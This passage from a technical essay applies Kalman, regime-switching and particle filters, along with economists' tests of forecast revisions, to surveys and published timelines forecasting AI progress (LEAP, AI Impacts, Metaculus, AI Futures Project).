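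Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The estimate also includes models that Anthropic has not released. Zvi notes that, from public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once when Mythos appeared and that its rate did not change.

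The filter will forecast too much growth if experts report a one-time jump as a faster trend. Suppose the index rises by an extra 5 points in one year only, and the experts report that year's growth as the trend. With a filter gain of 0.48, the estimated trend rises by 2.4 points per year, and the five-year forecast is 12 points too high. Later surveys would correct this, but people are most likely to read the first forecast after a breakthrough.

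### Choosing between two rates

If the forecaster thinks the trend has a few distinct speeds, it makes sense to track the probability of each one. Statisticians call the speeds regimes. Take a slow regime of 8 points per year and a fast one of 15, and suppose that a survey reads y with error variance r. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the fast regime by the ratio of two normal densities, which simplifies to

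exp[(15 − 8)(y − 11.5)/r].

A reading of 11.5 is halfway between the two rates, so it leaves the odds of the fast regime unchanged. With r = 9, a reading of 15 multiplies those odds by 15.2. A forecaster who initially gave the fast regime a 10% probability, or odds of one to nine, would raise it to 63%.

Bias has a large effect on this calculation. If the panel's answers are 3 points too high, its 15 is equivalent to an unbiased 12, and the belief rises only to 14%. If they are 3 points too low, its 15 is equivalent to 18, and the belief rises to 95%. Evidence suggests that panels have mostly underestimated AI progress, so a high answer deserves somewhat more weight than the simple calculation gives it.

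With a 63% probability of the faster regime, the average trend is 12.4 points per year, which matches neither regime. Over five years, the index would rise by 75 points under the faster regime and 40 under the slower one. A single forecast of 62 points would hide this difference, so it is better to publish both figures with their probabilities.

A switching model also allows the regime to change. If the chance of a switch in either direction is 5% a year, the 63% probability of the faster regime falls to 62% before the next survey. A second reading of 15 raises it to 96% and puts the average trend at 14.7. The Kalman filter in the running example, starting from an estimate of 8, would have reached only 13.1 after the same two readings. But the switching model's estimate can't go beyond the rates the model contains. If the true trend were 22, its estimate would never rise above 15, while the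 Kalman filter's would gradually reach 22.

Letting the trend vary randomly within each regime solves that problem, but the forecaster then needs a separate Kalman filter for every possible sequence of regimes. The number of sequences doubles with each survey, reaching 1,024 after ten surveys and more than a million after twenty. Practical versions merge the sequences after each survey into one normal distribution per regime. This loses information about the past, and the loss matters most when the regimes are hard to distinguish.

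### Filters for curved equations

The Kalman filter also needs a linear measurement equation, and the equations for several survey questions aren't linear. For example, an expert who says how many years the index will take to rise 40 points is reporting 40/g plus an error. The extended Kalman filter replaces this curve with its tangent at the current estimate of g, then uses the ordinary formulas. It takes hardly any more computation than the original filter, and it works well when the curve is nearly straight over the range of likely values of g.

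The starting belief of 8 ± 6 points per year is too wide for the extended filter's tangent approximation. At 8 points per year, the predicted answer is 5 years, and the tangent falls by 0.625 years for each additional point per year. If the expert answers 10 years, with a standard deviation of 1 year, the filter moves the estimate to 0.5 points per year, with a standard deviation of 1.5. However, an answer of 10 years implies a trend of about 4 points per year. Converting the answer to a trend before the update avoids most of this error.

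The unscented filter evaluates the curve itself at a few chosen points. For a single state there are usually three, at the estimate and at 1.7 standard deviations either side. For a trend estimated at 8 ± 2.1, the points are 4.4, 8 and 11.6, and the weighted average of the curve's values there gives a predicted answer of 5.4 years. The tangent gives 5.0 because it does not account for a slow trend delaying the date more than a fast one advances it. Each extra state adds only two points, so the amount of computation grows slowly. But with 8 ± 6, the lowest point is a trend of −2.4, and the formula then puts the threshold date 17 years in the past.

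Weather forecasters, who have to track millions of quantities, often use an ensemble filter. It runs perhaps a hundred simulated copies of the state, each with its own random shocks, and estimates the variances from their spread. This makes very large models practical to compute, though a small ensemble can produce correlations that are only chance. The update is still linear, so it handles regimes badly. Suppose 90% of the copies start at 8 and 10% at 15, and a survey gives a value of 15. The filter shifts the first group to about 10.3, apart from random noise, whereas the correct update leaves 37% of the probability at 8 and moves the rest to 15.

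A particle filter handles this correctly. It also keeps many guesses, called particles, but it leaves them where they are and multiplies each one's weight by the probability of the new reading under that guess. Then it draws a new set in proportion to the weights. It can handle ceilings, regimes and heavy-tailed errors in the same way, and more particles make it more accurate.

A particle filter fails when too few particles are near the truth. In the three-survey example, an ordinary third reading of 13 would leave 1,000 particles worth about 870 equally weighted ones. The surprising reading of 30 would leave them worth about four, so the result would depend mostly on luck. The number of particles needed also grows very quickly with the number of states. An ordinary laptop can run a million particles for a model with one trend, an acceleration and a panel bias, so the amount of computation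 is no reason to avoid the method in that case.

The probability of a break is hard to estimate from the record so far. Epoch AI's four years of data contain one clear break. If breaks arrive at random, that is compatible with any rate from one every 160 years to more than one a year. An annual probability of 5% gives a 23% chance of at least one new break in the next five years, while an annual probability of 25% gives a 76% chance.

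## Testing the method against how AI forecasts have been revised

A forecaster who publishes an estimate after every survey builds up a record of revisions. Anyone with that record can detect a badly tuned filter without knowing the true trend, because a correct filter's revisions follow a few simple rules.

### How a correct filter revises

If the model and its variances are right, the innovations average zero, each has variance P⁻ + r, and one innovation doesn't help predict the next. In the steady state of the running example, which uses invented numbers, the variance is 8.32 + 9 = 17.32, so the standard deviation is 4.2 points per year.

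Each revision is the gain K times the innovation, so nobody should be able to predict its direction either. Its variance is

K²(P⁻ + r) = KP⁻ = P⁻ − P,

where P is the variance just after the survey. The variance of a revision therefore equals the amount of uncertainty that the survey removes. In the steady state each survey removes the qΔ that drift has added, which is 4 in the example, so the estimate should typically move by 2 points per year at each yearly survey. An estimate that hardly moves for a decade would be as suspicious as one that jumps by 6 points every year.

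The next table shows what happens to a filter that uses q = 4 when the trend really moves more or less than that.

| True q | Standard deviation of innovations | Correlation between successive innovations | Standard deviation of revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | −0.16 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 4.2 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 5.8 | 0.25 | 2.8 |

If the gain is too low, the estimate lags behind the trend, so a reading above the forecast tends to be followed by another. If the gain is too high, the estimate overshoots, and the next reading tends to miss the forecast in the opposite direction.

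These signs take many surveys to detect. A correlation of 0.25 would take about 64 yearly surveys to reach twice its standard error. The size of the revisions is more informative, but after ten surveys a correct filter could still produce a standard deviation from 1.1 to 2.9 points. The filter in the last row would therefore usually pass. The three surveys in the earlier example gave innovations of 4, 2.8 and 0.25, all well within the predicted range. All three were positive, but three innovations would have the same sign by chance one time in four.

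### Tests from economics

Economists have applied similar tests to professional forecasters for decades. In *Forecasting Efficiency*, Nordhaus (1987) called a forecast weakly efficient if past forecasts contain nothing that would improve it. Revisions and errors should then be uncorrelated with earlier revisions. He tested forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and in 50 of 51 tests successive revisions were positively correlated, so a forecaster who had just raised an estimate was likely to raise it again.

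Slow revision produces this pattern. The panel from an earlier section moves only halfway towards the current trend each year, so half of each revision carries over into the next, and successive revisions have a correlation of 0.5.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, compared the errors of forecasts with the revisions that came before them. Their data covered professional forecasters and other groups in the United States and elsewhere, and they found pervasive evidence that people were slow to take in new information. That need not mean that any individual was irrational. Suppose that each expert runs a correct Kalman filter on a private reading of some quantity x, with errors unrelated to anyone else's. In the average over a large panel the errors cancel, so the panel's mean forecast M moves from its old value M⁻ to

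M = M⁻ + K(x − M⁻).

Rearranging gives the error that remains:

x − M = (M − M⁻)(1 − K)/K.

With K = 0.48, a panel whose average has just risen by 1 point is still about 1.1 points too low. No single expert could have known this, because each saw only one noisy reading. If the experts all share the same error, the panel behaves like one person and the effect disappears. Experts on AI panels probably share some of their error, but not all of it.

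Pushing every revision further in the same direction could correct for this, but the size of the correction needed may change over time. The relation between errors and revisions shifted in American inflation forecasts between 1970 and 2021, according to *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?*, which describes work by the economist Roman Frydman and a co-author.

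Another test asks whether people change their minds more than they learn. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, define the movement of a probability p as the sum of its squared changes, and its uncertainty as p(1 − p). If p changes to p′, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′).

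A rational forecaster's current probability equals the average of the values it might later take, so p − p′ averages zero, and so does the whole expression. Expected movement must therefore equal the expected fall in uncertainty. The same holds for estimates of a quantity when uncertainty is measured by variance, and the rule for the filter's revisions is a special case of this result.

The result allows more changes of mind than one might expect. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 40%, then 55%, 35%, 50% and 30%, and the event does not happen. Although these forecasts look erratic, the squared changes, including the final drop to zero, add up to 0.215. The initial uncertainty was 0.24, so the forecaster moved slightly less than average.

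Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty justified. People whose forecasts moved a lot on one question tended to show the same pattern on others, so a survey organiser could use the measure to decide whose revisions should get less weight. Prices in a large sports betting market passed the test after the researchers removed very rapid fluctuations.

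Random error in the answers also adds twice its variance to the movement at each revision. If a panelist's monthly answers have random error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the error adds 0.3 to the total over five years, more than the 0.24 in the example above.

Forecasters revise too little in some studies and too much in others. Averaging explains part of the difference, because it removes individual noise and leaves the group's slow response. The strength of the news may matter too. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports, from an experiment and from betting and financial market data, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. If AI experts do the same, they will revise their forecasts too much after a minor benchmark result and too little after a real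 break in the trend.

### LEAP's repeated question

LEAP's question about the importance of AI by 2040 is the best opportunity so far to compare the same people's answers over time. Its scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The experts' average rose by 0.20, from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose by 0.39, from 7.50 to 7.89. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, of the 264 people who answered both times, 15% raised their answer by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one.

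Whether that is a lot of movement depends on how uncertain the experts were. In the later survey, they gave on average 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. If we split the remaining 30% into 20% at level 7 and 10% at level 6, the mean is 8.06 and the variance is about 1.3. This variance includes disagreement between experts, so a typical expert's own variance must be smaller.

If the variance of a forecast for 2040 falls at an even rate until then, it should fall by about 0.07 in nine months, which is about a twentieth of the remaining time. A typical revision over nine months should then be about a quarter of a level. The two group averages moved by roughly this amount.

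Individual answers moved much more. Since 26% of people changed theirs by more than one level, the average squared change must be above 0.26, and is about 0.8 if the changes follow a bell curve. If rational updating explained a value of 0.8, nine months of news would have had to remove more than a third of the uncertainty about a date some fourteen years away. It seems more likely that many people could not reproduce their own earlier judgement. A random error of about 0.6 levels in each answer would account for the excess.

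Most of that noise cancels in the average. If about 200 of the 264 were experts, the standard error of their average change is about 0.06, so the rise of 0.20 is very unlikely to be chance. The panel may still have updated by the wrong amount. If it is slow to update, with the coefficient of 1.1 from the illustration above, its average would still have to rise by another 0.2 levels. We can't tell whether it is slow, because the panel was asked only twice, which gives one revision, and it takes at least two to test whether one predicts the next.

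### Dates that drift by themselves

Most other AI forecasts reach the public as a median date, the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance. Such dates tend to move later even when there is no news. Suppose an event has the same chance of happening every year, and its median date is ten years away. If a year passes and nothing happens, the median is still ten years away, so the date is now a year later. A critic could call this a series of failed predictions, though the forecaster's view has not changed.

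AI Impacts' 2023 survey gives a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. If 2027 passes without it and nobody learns anything else, the new median is the date by which the old forecast gave a 55% chance. On a smooth curve through the two published points, that date is around 2050.

This drift changes how the survey's history looks. Grace and colleagues give these dates for a 50% chance:

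| Survey | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date for all tasks hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. But if respondents in 2016 thought the chance was about the same each year, six years without the event should have moved the date to about 2067. The 2022 date is seven years earlier than that, so respondents were in effect expecting faster progress. The date for all occupations moved 28 years later over the same period, far more than six years without the event would explain, and then 48 years earlier in 2023. The two questions describe nearly the same event, so opposite movements of this size reflect the samples and the wording more than they reflect AI.

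Forecasts on the survey's narrower questions also drifted. Compared with 2016, the dates for 15 of 18 tasks had moved later. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates for 21 of 32 tasks moved earlier and 11 moved later, with an average shift of one year earlier.

Metaculus's forecasts for general AI moved the other way in 2025. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026 Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, both two years later than a year before. Until then the forecasts had long been getting shorter, from a median of 50 years away in 2020. A curve through the earlier forecast (25% by 2027 and 50% by 2031) implies that a year without general AI would by itself have moved the median back by one to two years, depending on whether "by 2027" means the start or the end of the year. Between half and nearly all of the two-year shift may therefore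 be drift rather than a change of mind.

The probability of a fixed event is a better basis for a test. On the same curve, the forecasters gave general AI about a 39% chance of arriving by 2029, including about 12% in the first year. If it arrived that year, the probability would become 100%. If it didn't, the probability should fall to 31%, and

0.12 × 100% + 0.88 × 31% = 39%.

The possible changes balance exactly, though changes in a median date need not. The actual figure a year later was 25%, so about 6 points of the fall reflect other news or a change in forecasters.

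Even this probability will fall year after year while nothing happens. Augenblick and Rabin give a similar example, in which a politician will win an election unless he makes a gaffe first. Each day without a gaffe raises his chances slightly, so a rational observer may revise upwards a hundred times in a row. The rare gaffe, which drops his chances to zero, offsets these small rises. Anyone who tested only the days without a gaffe would wrongly conclude that the observer was biased. General AI has not arrived, so all forecasts of it so far come from the equivalent of those days.

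### Two forecasters and the same news

The AI Futures Project has one of the most detailed public records of individual revisions. The table gives the median dates of two members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, for AI that at least matches the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The dates up to January 2026 come from the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half reported in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

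| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| End of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
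| April 2026 | mid-2029 | mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's first two dates are rough reconstructions from probabilities he gave for 2040, and his third is for a "point of no return" rather than the technology itself. A year on its own stands for the middle of that year.

Both men moved their forecasts earlier for years, then later during 2025, then earlier again. Excluding periods without a change, each man revised in the same direction as his previous revision six times out of eight. If the directions were tosses of a fair coin, twelve or more repeats out of sixteen would happen about 4% of the time, which a critic might take as evidence that the two should have predicted their revisions.

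That calculation wrongly treats the two histories as independent. In February 2025 Kokotajlo moved to 2028 mainly because of an argument that Lifland and a colleague were developing. In April 2026 both responded to METR's new test suite and to the same newly tested models. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. If the two histories amount to a single one, the right comparison is six repeats out of eight, and coin tosses would produce at least that many 14% of the time. By the earlier formula for correlated experts, ten forecasters whose revisions have a correlation of 0.8 count as 1.2 independent ones, so a month in which all ten move the same way is little more than one observation.

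Drift also contributes to the later dates. Between April 2025 and April 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved a net of about one year later, as a constant yearly chance would have produced without any news. But the movements within that year were larger than drift can easily explain. His median moved almost two and a half years later in the first nine months, then one and a half years earlier in the next three.

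Some of these revisions corrected mistakes rather than responding to news. Lifland's move to 2033 in July 2025 followed corrections to the project's model. A rational forecaster cannot know which errors a model contains, but can allow for their usual effect. Lifland did this in April 2025 by putting the superhuman coder milestone in 2030, when the model's output was December 2028. He now thinks 2030 looks closer to the truth.

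The question has also changed. In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project reports slightly earlier dates, but all its forecasts now assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, the forecasters had not settled whether to allow for deliberate slowdowns, and some had assumed that none would happen. This change could affect the dates a good deal. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance of arrival by 2029 and a 20% chance of a slowdown that would rule out arrival by then. Assuming no slowdown raises the 40% to 50%, so 2029 becomes the median without any news about AI.

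A median also doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data would reduce the uncertainty. The project replied that it should on average, but that uncertainty could easily rise if arrival began to look further away, because the possible dates would then spread over more years. This agrees with Augenblick and Rabin's result that uncertainty must fall on average, but not every time.

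### What a proper test would need

A proper test would ask the same people the same questions several times. Each question, such as whether a named index will pass 175 by the end of next year, should have fixed wording and a fixed deadline.

The organisers would also have to keep every respondent's full distribution, because the test can't detect irrational updating from medians alone. Augenblick and Rabin prove that without some information about the variance, any series of estimates is compatible with rational updating. For example, someone whose expected value for an index swings between 160 and 180 every month might be rational if extreme outcomes were possible. Yes-or-no events don't have this problem, because the probability determines the variance.

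As a rule of thumb, the same researchers recommend a total movement of at least 3 before relying on the usual significance test. A question that starts at 50% contributes 0.25 on average by the time it resolves, and one that starts at 10% contributes 0.09. Reaching 3 therefore takes about 12 questions that start at 50% or 33 that start at 10%, and more if the same model releases decide several of them. A dozen questions asked four times each would fill eight or nine of LEAP's usual waves. By asking a few of them again within a fortnight, the organisers could measure how closely people reproduce their own answers and subtract that noise from the movement.

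Revision tests also need to be used alongside data on outcomes, because a panel with a constant bias can pass every revision test. Coibion and Gorodnichenko's test already requires outcomes because it uses forecast errors.

None of the AI records meets all these conditions. LEAP has the right people and collects distributions, but its repeated question will not resolve until 2040. AI Impacts repeats its questions to mostly different respondents. Metaculus has a long history of forecasts on one question, but from a changing group of forecasters. The AI Futures Project has kept the same two forecasters, but its question has changed. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. None of the reports on these records includes a formal test of whether the revisions were predictable or too large. The closest precedent is Augenblick and Rabin's study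 of geopolitical forecasts, whose questions resolved within a few years at most.
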